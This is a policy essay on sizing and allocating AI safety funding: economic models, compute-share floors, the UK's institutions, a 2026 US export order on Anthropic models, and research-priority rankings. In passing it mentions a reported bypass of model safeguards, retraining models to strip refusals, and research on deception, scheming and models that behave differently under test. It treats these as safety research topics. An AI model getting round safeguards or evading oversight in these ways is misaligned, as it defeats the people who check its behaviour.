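None of these arguments gives an amount. The simplest proposal is a fixed share. Bengio and colleagues, in a paper that *Science* published in May 2024, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to spending on capabilities. For a funder with a budget of £300 million for AI research, the rule is:

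safety spending ≥ ⅓ × £300 million = £100 million

The paper supports a large increase by noting that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. It does not derive the figure of one third from an estimate of risk or of what research can achieve, so the figure is best understood as a demand that safety become a main activity of the field.

The rule is easy to remember, and the spending it requires grows with the industry. But it ties safety spending to the AI research budget rather than to the danger. If a health ministry doubles its research on AI that reads X-rays, it must spend twice as much on safety, though the danger from frontier models is the same. A country that funds no AI research owes nothing, however exposed it is. The paper's list of eligible research is also broad, running from reducing bias to defences against biological attack, so a company could relabel a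 good deal of ordinary product work as safety research.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a version of the idea with more attention to cheating. US developers would spend a minimum share of their computing power, for example 25%, on safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety work from capability work, and most research is probably a mixture, so the proposal requires companies to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor, so the public-goods problem that normally discourages safety research would discourage capability research instead.

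Companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments because rivals could read them. AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if all of it ended up supporting capability work, and raise the minimum once the system produced real safety research.

Any such floor needs an audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log who ran each computing job and what it was for. They argue that determined cheaters could defeat the basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Official policy has not gone this far. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 commits them to monitoring their models but, as Gan notes, sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

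### An economic model of the whole risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value of the lives at risk. US agencies value a typical American's life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could reasonably pay 5–10% of their income every year to remove it, provided the spending worked.

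In the full model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period. The person cares only about people now alive. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth as much in reduced risk as it would have been in consumption. This gives a formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the probability of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones first tries cautious round numbers of η = 0.01, δ = 1% and v = 180. The right-hand side is then 0.018, so it could be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP.

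The detailed version assumes a 1% risk after ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. It also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result varies a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change from the main assumptions | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
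|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was right to spend at least 1%. In 33% it was right to spend nothing. Zero is the best answer when

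e × T × W < 1

where e is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the value of removing that part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the model would recommend spending nothing at all.

The whole result therefore depends on effectiveness, the number about which least is known. Jones assumes a value for it and tests a range of others. The 1% risk is less of a weakness because a survey of AI researchers that he cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, but he concedes that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. Jones told Gilson (2026) "I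 can't tell you exactly" when discussing the right number.

The model's answer covers everything that might reduce the risk, including regulation and physical defences, so a research ministry can't treat it as a research budget. The model also treats the population as making one joint decision. A person acting alone who spent 15.8% of their income on AI safety would change almost nothing, and a single country has a milder version of the same problem, because other countries benefit from its research without paying.

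The model does show that a case for large spending need not rest on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should carry great weight in today's decisions. Shulman and Thornley argue the same for catastrophes in general, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do. They think one prominent longtermist argument is unsuitable for a democratic government because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive.

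### Moving computing power to safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much computing power, rather than money, safety research would require. One laboratory starts by giving 50% of its chips to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Shifting more chips to safety research would reduce service now if they came from customers, or delay better models if they came from capability research.

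Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later danger by e⁻ˢ. Half of the learning happens even without dedicated chips, for example from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The model covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. It assumes a 75% chance of losing control in that time if policy doesn't change.

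Gan then allows customers to lose a fixed amount of service, about two months' worth over the period. If the laboratory keeps its division of chips constant throughout, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because early knowledge protects against all the later dangers. The best such plan starts with more than a third of the chips in safety and reduces that share over time. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

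For a small programme, taking chips from customers costs less than taking them from capability research, if customers can quickly use the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end. Larger programmes should take chips from both.

The large reductions come mostly from an assumption about how productive safety research is. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by AI Futures Project and sets productivity so that a 12-month pause would reduce it to 40%. This implies that, at the ordinary 5% share, safety research halves the remaining danger about every eight months. No experiment supports such a rate. Gan also chooses the size of the customers' sacrifice in advance, so the model shows what a given sacrifice would achieve but not how large it should be. The model includes no taxpayers or public research fund. Governments can still draw a lesson about timing from it, because under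 most of the conditions Gan tested, money for safety is worth more before the most dangerous systems exist.

### A break-even test

A government can also start from a budget and work out how much good it would have to do. The calculation is:

required cut in risk = annual cost ÷ (population × value of a prevented death)

The value of a prevented death is not the price of a particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. A round £2 million is close to the value that British officials use when they assess road safety schemes. The UK has about 69 million people, so the lives at stake are worth £138 trillion on this measure. For a programme that costs £66 million a year:

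£66 million ÷ £138 trillion ≈ 0.00000048

Each year's spending would pay for itself if it cut the probability of human extinction by about 1 in 2.1 million, for example from 1% to 0.99995%. It costs each resident 96p and would have to save an expected 33 lives to break even. Using a higher value of life, such as the American one, or counting people in other countries would lower the threshold.

The threshold is a weak test because it is so low that almost anything seems to pass. Nobody can observe a change of 1 in 2.1 million in a risk that experts cannot estimate to the nearest percentage point. The break-even figure is only what the programme must achieve, and it would be the same for an institute whose staff did nothing all year, so it can't be used to judge what the programme does achieve.

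Breaking the benefit into steps makes it look less certain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI would otherwise kill everyone, a 1% chance that the programme finds a way to prevent it, a 10% chance that developers adopt the remedy in time, and a 5% chance that nobody else would have found it. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 2 million chance that the programme prevents the catastrophe, just enough to justify the cost. If the chance of adoption is 1% instead of 10%, the programme costs about ten times what it is worth. All four numbers are guesses, and a reasonable person could change any of them by a factor of ten.

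A small increase in risk counts as much as an equally small reduction. Safety research sometimes makes models more capable, and a company might release a dangerous model because a test wrongly indicated that it was safe. If the programme had a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe, that expected harm would be twice the break-even benefit.

A programme can also pass the test without being the best use of the money. If road schemes were available at £2 million per death prevented, the same £66 million could save about 33 lives, and officials could be fairly confident of that result. The money could also fund a different AI safety programme with a better chance of success, and that programme would have the same break-even figure.

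## Building national models or studying existing ones

A government that sets up one budget for foundation models and safety, as Britain did in April 2023, first has to decide whether to train a model. It could pay for a national model, buy access to models that companies have already built, or leave development to companies and employ people to look for dangers in their models. Training a large model costs far more than testing one, and how much training one helps safety researchers depends on what they want to find out.

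### What researchers can learn from each

Many experiments need only a way to send a model questions or tasks and record what it does. RealityTest worked this way. Researchers can also try to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack this way, though the developer may close their accounts if they keep asking for malware.

Other experiments need a model's weights. To build a lie detector, researchers can feed the model thousands of true and false statements, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and train a small program to tell the two sets apart. They can then add the pattern typical of true statements to those numbers while the model answers a question, and see whether it lies less. They can also retrain a model to stop refusing requests, which reveals abilities that the refusals had hidden.

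A few experiments require control over training. Suppose researchers suspect that a model learned to deceive from stories about deceitful robots. They could train two models in the same way, except that one never sees the stories, and then give both the same honesty test.

| Research question | What the researchers need |
|---|---|
| Does the model admit to being AI? | An interface |
| Can a model find flaws in a bank's software? | An interface, with permission to attempt attacks |
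| Does the model treat a statement as false while asserting it? | The weights, or a developer willing to run the experiment |
| Can further training remove its refusals? | The weights, or a retraining service from the developer |
| Which documents taught it to deceive? | Training data, code and computing power |

None of this strictly requires a national model. Researchers can download open-weight models and run small training experiments on university computers. A national model would let them study training at a larger scale, with complete records of what went into it. But a lie detector that works on a modest British model may fail on a much more capable American one. Nor can researchers learn how dangerous a particular frontier model is by studying a different model.

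### The AI Council's case for a national model

The strongest early call for Britain to build its own language models came from the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government. In a draft memo of December 2022, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, the council warned ministers that they risked "handing the keys" to a strategic technology to overseas companies. Hostile states could use language models to spread disinformation or find weaknesses in software, and Britain would need its own models to respond. The council thought open-source models would develop too slowly to meet this need. British start-ups lacked the long-term capital available in America, and academics lacked the computing power. It therefore recommended investment in "a national and sovereign LLM" (large language model), which could also support public services.

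By April 2023 the council had widened the plan. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), written by a subgroup under the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, set out seven jobs for a national capability. Two of them, testing models rigorously and making sure they were developed responsibly, were mainly about safety. The others were growth, adoption in public services, open research, international cooperation and national security. Under the plan, the government could own some of what it needed, get access to the rest through private companies, and collaborate with allies.

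An annex to the paper proposed something closer to the third option, studying other people's models. Its example was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). The United States founded NACA in 1915 because it feared falling behind Europe in aviation. NACA's laboratory in Virginia tested new aircraft in wind tunnels and in flight before deployment, but did not build them. Its engineers and test pilots worked together on faults that appeared in service. In 1941 a NACA engineer wrote a report on what makes an aircraft handle satisfactorily, and the council credited NACA with the first national standards in that area. The council suggested a similar "proving ground" for AI, where public scientists would test models built by industry.

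AISI now does much of what the annex described. But the comparison with NACA has a weakness that became important in 2026. Unlike NACA, which tested American aircraft for America, a British laboratory has to test models that mostly belong to foreign companies, which can refuse to hand them over.

### The objection to building

LessWrong critics of the 2023 task force feared that it would worsen the AI race and take money away from safety work. A British model would worsen the race only if it were good enough to give the leaders reason to fear Britain as a competitor. The £100 million budget of 2023 was too small for that. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about the effect of extra competitors, a budget large enough to give Britain a frontier model would also be large enough to worsen the race.

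The complaint about money applies even to a mediocre model. Engineers who spend a year cleaning data and keeping thousands of chips running will learn a good deal about training, but most of their work is not specific to safety. *Generative AI Policy Brief* (Glenster and Gilbert, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion on economic grounds. It advises Britain to use its strengths in safe and ethical AI and to support companies that build applications, instead of competing to develop foundation models.

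Supporters of a national model had a reply that does not rely on safety research. A 2023 guest editorial for the Foundation for Science and Technology asked whether Britain would accept having no major part in a technology as important as the World Wide Web. That is a reasonable question for an industry ministry, but it does not justify taking the money from a safety budget. The security argument, that a foreign government might one day withdraw the models Britain relies on, is more serious.

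### The loss of access in June 2026

The prediction came true on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", an order requiring a single company to obtain an export licence for specified products. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm described extending export controls to AI models and to providing access to them as unprecedented.

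Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, which about 50 organisations were using to find and repair security flaws. Fable 5 was the public version, with stronger safeguards. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the US government had learned of a way to bypass those safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was minor. In a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying with the directive, but its other models would stay available. It reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*).

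Britain did not get an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Downing Street spent the weekend asking for one and that a source close to President Trump put the chance at zero. On 26 June the US government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. Anthropic was then still arranging access to Mythos 5 for international partners.

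AISI lost access too, according to Coleman and Lawrence in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. Previously, when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, AISI had been the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It had also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the government had used those tests to advise companies and regulators on their defences.

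AISI kept what it had already learned, but the order prevented further testing, such as checking whether a repair to the safeguards worked. The harm to ordinary users was also small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days and few organisations could have come to depend on it.

The events of September were arguably worse for safety research, although they affected far fewer people. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep other new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had still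 been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The White House changed its mind in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

### Whether a British model would have helped

The episode shows that a decision in Washington can within hours end Britain's access to the best models and its safety institute's ability to examine them. Oxford Martin School researchers briefed MPs on this danger (*Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*), and a Commons committee warned a day later that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for technology.

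It is much less clear that a national model is the remedy. AISI wanted to know what Mythos 5 could do and whether its safeguards held, and it could not have learned either by studying a British model.

For a company or a public service that had lost Fable 5, the benefit depends on what else was available:

benefit = chance of losing access × length of the loss × (value of the British model − value of the best model still available)

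A British model provides no benefit if it is no better than the best model still available, however likely Britain is to lose access to the others. In June, Anthropic's older models and those of its American competitors kept working, so a British model would have had to beat all of them to be worth using. A longer ban covering every American company would change this, because the alternatives would be open-weight models and whatever Britain had built.

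Lord Tarassenko argued for building a British model in the Lords debate four days after the order. He expected the United States to restrict access again and did not want Britain to rely on Chinese open models. He said the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, could lead a team to train the model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", with data from organisations such as the BBC and the Met Office. He declared an interest as a senior adviser to the institute. At that price the model would probably be far behind the frontier. It might still summarise patients' notes or answer questions about tax during a long ban, but it would not find the software flaws that cyber defenders valued Mythos for finding.

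Coleman and Lawrence prefer a cheaper form of insurance. They want critical public systems to be able to switch between suppliers and, if necessary, to open models running in Britain. They also want Britain to control enough computing power to keep essential services going. A foreign supplier could not withdraw an open model already running on British computers by closing an account. Civil servants could also practise the switch in advance to find out which services need a better model than the open ones.

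They also propose giving American companies good terms for data centres in return for guaranteed access to AI. But a contract with a company does not bind the US government, which could still restrict access. They expect the companies to lobby Washington if it does so again. Anthropic already had strong reason to lobby in June, when it had lost the use of its two newest models, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter supporting it, but the controls still lasted nearly three weeks.

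Coleman and Lawrence call safety expertise Britain's main source of leverage. The June order is evidence against this, since AISI's expertise did not protect its access. The October reversal may support their claim, but the reports do not include the White House's reasons for agreeing to it. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, calls any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

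Even if McBride is right about AISI's access, the safety budget should not fund a competitor to Mythos. AISI could still test models after their public release and study open-weight models in depth. A model meant to keep public services running is a safeguard against interference by a supplier's government, and ministers should compare its cost with that of other safeguards.

### How Britain divides the work

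Britain now divides the original task force's work among separate bodies. AISI kept the safety research, while the Sovereign AI Fund, which began in April 2026 with £500 million, backs companies. Two university laboratories, announced in June 2026, will look for new ways of building AI.

The fund works like a venture capital firm. Besides buying shares, it can offer a start-up as many as a million hours of processor time on public supercomputers, and visa decisions within a working day, according to the UK government. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists among its investments Ineffable Intelligence, which works on new learning algorithms, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines. The aim is to own parts of the supply chain, such as new kinds of chip, that other countries will need. In Hansard's *Sovereign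 AI Fund* (2026), the government's spokesperson said the fund was not designed to achieve "total UK self-sufficiency".

Cosine, one of the companies with time on the public supercomputers, is nevertheless trying to build a national model of sorts. It plans to train Lumen Sovereign from scratch instead of adapting an open model, and aimed to have it in use by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. Cosine had raised only $8 million, but its earlier coding models had done well in independent tests and could handle the old programming languages still used in many banking and defence systems. IT Brief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026) reports that BT, HSBC and BAE Systems are among the organisations that agreed to help design the model, and that all training is to take place on the Isambard-AI supercomputer.

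A specialised model like this is a more plausible British product than a general rival to Fable. Its value to safety research depends on the terms of government support. When the government announced the supercomputer awards, it said it had secured first refusal on future investments in several of the companies, but it did not mention requiring them to let safety researchers examine their models, a condition that would have cost very little to add.

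The two laboratories do basic research. They will share up to £60 million over six years, plus computing power worth tens of millions, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. An even split would give each about £5 million a year, but most of the money depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. University College London leads SOFAIR, which will design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, perhaps including home computers. Oxford leads BOLD, which will study how AI could learn without vast central data centres, and will also work on robots. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, said in the announcement by UKRI, the public body that funds both, that Britain cannot win by trying to outspend the largest companies.

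Neither laboratory exists mainly for safety, but their open models could help safety researchers, who would know exactly how the models were trained and could repeat the training with changes. Success could create a safety problem, however. Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to develop technology for checking whether the United States and China comply with any future agreement to slow AI development, partly by detecting hidden computing power. If BOLD found a way to train powerful AI without large data centres, inspectors would have much less to look for.

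### OpenEuroLLM

The European Union is funding public models more directly through OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project that began in February 2025. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project's 20 universities, companies and computing centres, which are developing open-source language models that cover all the EU's official languages. The EU provides €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget, and the partners can also apply for time on European public supercomputers.

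Its early results include 38 small models, released in 2025 with a related European project that collects training text. Each model has about two billion weights and concentrates on one language, so researchers can compare how well the available text in languages such as Finnish and Greek prepares a model for the same kinds of task. The models are useful for such comparisons but could not have replaced Fable 5 for a British company in June 2026.

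OpenEuroLLM has a clearer reason to exist than a general British model would, because commercial developers have less incentive to serve speakers of Maltese or Latvian than speakers of English. Safety researchers may benefit most from its commitment to publish data and code along with the weights, because they need these to find out how training produces a particular behaviour. A team in London can download all of this as easily as one in Prague, so Britain would gain little by paying for its own version.

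## Choosing which safety research to fund

Even a fund that pays only for safety research has to turn most applicants away. The Alignment Project rejected more than 740 applications in its first round, and many of them probably dealt with real problems. A funder can compare projects by how large a risk they address, how much companies neglect the work, how likely it is to make progress, whether it needs government access or secrecy, and how much it would also make AI models more capable.

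### Five criteria

The size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so a small chance of an epidemic can outweigh a great many wrong train times.

How neglected a research area is matters because public money adds little where companies already spend heavily. Companies have little reason to pay for exploratory research that their rivals can use. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers would not fund this research either, because speculative new ways of building AI may be irrelevant to the products they insure.

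Neglected problems often offer less chance of progress. Companies may leave a problem alone because they don't know how to solve it, and a government may not know either. A funder that looked only for neglected problems could spend its whole budget on hopeless ones.

Some safety research requires government involvement, such as checking a model's answers about weapons against classified information. A project is less suitable for funding if it could also make models more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also help its developer build a stronger and more dangerous model. Funders find this criterion the hardest to apply.

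### Clark's list and Conjecture's plan

Two proposals from mid-2023 differed widely on how the British task force should use its £100 million. Jack Clark, in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, ranked its possible jobs from P0 (essential to doing anything useful) to P3 (nice to have). His P0 was the ability to query any frontier model. He thought an ordinary interface would be enough for about 90% of this work, and the task force would need a model's weights mainly when no interface existed, as with a leaked model.

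The top priority, P1, was to develop tests for misuse and misalignment. Among misuse tests, Clark preferred those that officials could judge better than companies could. P2 covered studies of AI's effects on society, better testing methods, a review of the field every six months, and ideas for regulation. He ranked some of these lower because universities and think tanks could do them as well, and others because they depended on the tests. He ranked grants last and considered them an easy way to feel useful and sometimes a "spectacular waste of time and money".

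Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) gave testing a smaller role. Conjecture wanted the task force to tell politicians and the public that companies were trying to build autonomous, superhuman systems that nobody knew how to control. It also wanted Britain to lead in creating a "CERN for AI", a secure multinational laboratory that would take research on powerful autonomous systems away from private companies. It proposed two limits on the computing power used to train a model. Companies that exceeded the lower one would face audits and close monitoring, and the government would ban training above the higher one by default.

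| Subject | Clark | Conjecture | Britain's later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Top priority | Useful, but cannot show that a model is safe | AISI tests many leading models before release |
| Information | A review every six months | Briefings for politicians, regular bulletins and a public dashboard | Support for an international scientific report |
| Other countries | No separate item | Help them set up task forces and work towards a shared laboratory | A summit in 2023, but no shared laboratory |
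| Regulation | Develop ideas after the tests work | Power to inspect companies and halt training | AISI still depends on companies' consent |
| Grants | Lowest priority | No proposal | The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project |

Clark and Conjecture both had an interest in the outcome, though that does not make their arguments wrong. Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, but he wrote the essay on paternity leave and presented it as his own view. His plan would have let Anthropic keep building and selling frontier models, but it would also have let officials check the company's claims. Conjecture was a London start-up that worked on alignment, and the ban it proposed would have mainly affected much larger developers.

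Britain's later choices were closer to Clark's list, especially its top priorities. This is weak evidence that he influenced them, because outside groups were already testing models for dangerous abilities. The government also put more emphasis on grants than he had advised. Conjecture's support for international work was in line with a summit that ministers had already announced, but the government did not adopt Conjecture's more radical ideas.

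The main disagreement was over what tests can achieve. Conjecture argued that testers find only the abilities that their questions bring out. Even if a test reveals a danger, a government that can only forbid release leaves the company with a finished model, which someone may steal or the company may use internally. Conjecture therefore wanted tests during training and the power to stop training. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports part of this argument. It argues that much safety research is risk evaluation, which is much less useful if nobody can restrain development.

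Clark would presumably reply that governments cannot write sensible rules about properties they cannot measure. Tests also have some value even when officials have no power to stop anything. British officials, for example, used AISI's results to advise companies on their defences. Conjecture's most important measures needed an act of Parliament more than a research budget, so a task force with money but no legal powers could do little except argue for them.

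### Research agendas without a ranking

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists priorities for AI safety research. A committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell drafted the list, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on agendas from companies, academics and public institutes. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss the draft. The final version followed several rounds of comments.

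The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides research into three categories. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers building a trustworthy system, from specifying what it should do to checking that it does it. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. The document excludes policy research, so it doesn't cover proposals such as Conjecture's proposed ban on large training runs. It highlights work that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information.

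A second meeting in May 2026 brought together a similar number of people from 13 countries. They made societal resilience, which had been a short part of the control category in 2025, a fourth category because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Research on resilience includes ways to repair vulnerable software faster and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The revision also gives more attention to open-weight models, which it puts 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and to models that behave differently when they detect a test. A companion report covers the management of AI agents.

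The 2026 version sorts its priorities by policy area, so an official responsible for child safety or cyberattacks can find the relevant research. But it does not help a finance minister decide which of the two areas deserves the next £10 million, which is much harder to agree on than whether both belong on a list.

The Alignment Project's agenda is narrower and has only two goals, containing misaligned AI systems and designing aligned ones. AISI divides these goals into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a mathematician or an economist can go straight to the relevant part. Some entries are longer, mostly because AISI's staff and collaborators have worked on them more, and AISI warns applicants not to mistake length for importance. It also accepts proposals on problems outside the list. A panel can compare alignment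 proposals with each other more easily than with proposals on child safety, and AISI made the hardest choice, which area to fund, before anyone applied.

### What 53 experts ranked highest

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, did produce a ranking. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical safety research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew well. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. They gave each area two marks from 1 to 5. For importance, they considered whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they considered whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied the average marks:

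promise = importance × tractability

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
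| Tests of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Securing access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The first five rows show the top five areas in the ranking. The last two show areas that experts considered important but hard to advance with $10 million. Machine-learning theory, such as the study of why very large networks work as well as they do, ranked near the bottom. It is a different subject from alignment theory, so its low ranking does not count directly against the Alignment Project's theoretical work.

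The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one had given it 4, the area's score would have been 19.83 and it would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues also invited many researchers to rank areas they had published in, and these researchers may have favoured their own subjects. The broad preference for practical tests is more believable, because it appears across many areas.

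The experts in the survey thought some projects were too big for its $10 million budget. The British task force had more than ten times that sum, so it could have considered those projects. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for security work of this kind. IAPS cited the survey in its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research.

The security company Irregular and RAND, an American research organisation, ranked AI security priorities in 2026 with input from more than 20 experts, and their results also depended on the criterion. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the most cost-effective priorities were basic shared resources, such as common ways to assess systems and respond to incidents. The most important ones usually required action by governments and large institutions, or difficult technical research. A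 small fund would do well to start with the cost-effective priorities, while a national government is one of the few bodies that can attempt the most important ones.

### Why the "drop in the bucket" reply is too simple

The area ranked first in the IAPS survey was research that predicts which abilities a larger model will have. One respondent worried that this research could help a company decide what to build next, which might cancel its benefit to safety.

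Hillebrandt had answered a broader version of this worry in 2023. If safety research does not make AI more capable, he argued, the British money is valuable. If it does, the effect is a drop in the bucket, because investors were putting $21 billion into the leading AI companies that year:

$125 million ÷ $21 billion ≈ 0.6%

This is a good reply to the fear that Britain would speed up AI by buying more chips or hiring more engineers. It is weaker where the money produces ideas, because every developer can copy an idea. If a safety project found a way to get 2% more out of all the companies' spending, that would be worth $420 million a year to them, more than three times the task force's budget.

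Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a safety idea that had a large commercial effect. Alignment researchers helped develop it to teach AI systems what people want, and it later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Some people think companies would have found it anyway. If so, the only harm from the safety research was that companies got the technique sooner, and nobody can measure well how much sooner.

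Even if Hillebrandt's figure shows that the British money was too small to affect capability, the money could still have affected safety, which was a much smaller field. If companies had spent 1% of the $21 billion, or $210 million, on safety, the British money would have increased that total by about 60%. It is therefore more useful to compare what a project adds to safety with what it adds to capability than to look at its share of all AI investment, which measures neither.

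The same problem affects larger plans. In Gan's model of how a laboratory divides its computing power, a regulator loses little by fixing the share for safety research before anyone knows how productive that research will be, provided that the research does not also advance capability. If it does, the loss depends on the share chosen and may be more than the regulator can accept.

### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

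Funders could try to measure the overlap between safety and general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied whether popular safety tests measure anything different from general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics and medicine. After putting the results on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capability score for each model.

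They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, with safer models higher, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. With no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1, or 100%, means the two tests rank the models in the same order, and −100% means the order is reversed. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low. The average correlation between the capability tests was 67.5%.

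| Test | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Being accurate and suitably confident | 95.5% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
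| Biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Comparing the Brier score and the calibration error with accuracy on a general knowledge test shows how a choice of metric can mislead. If one model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, while another assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time, both have a calibration error of zero because their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other. A company could therefore train a more accurate model and present its better Brier score as progress on safety.

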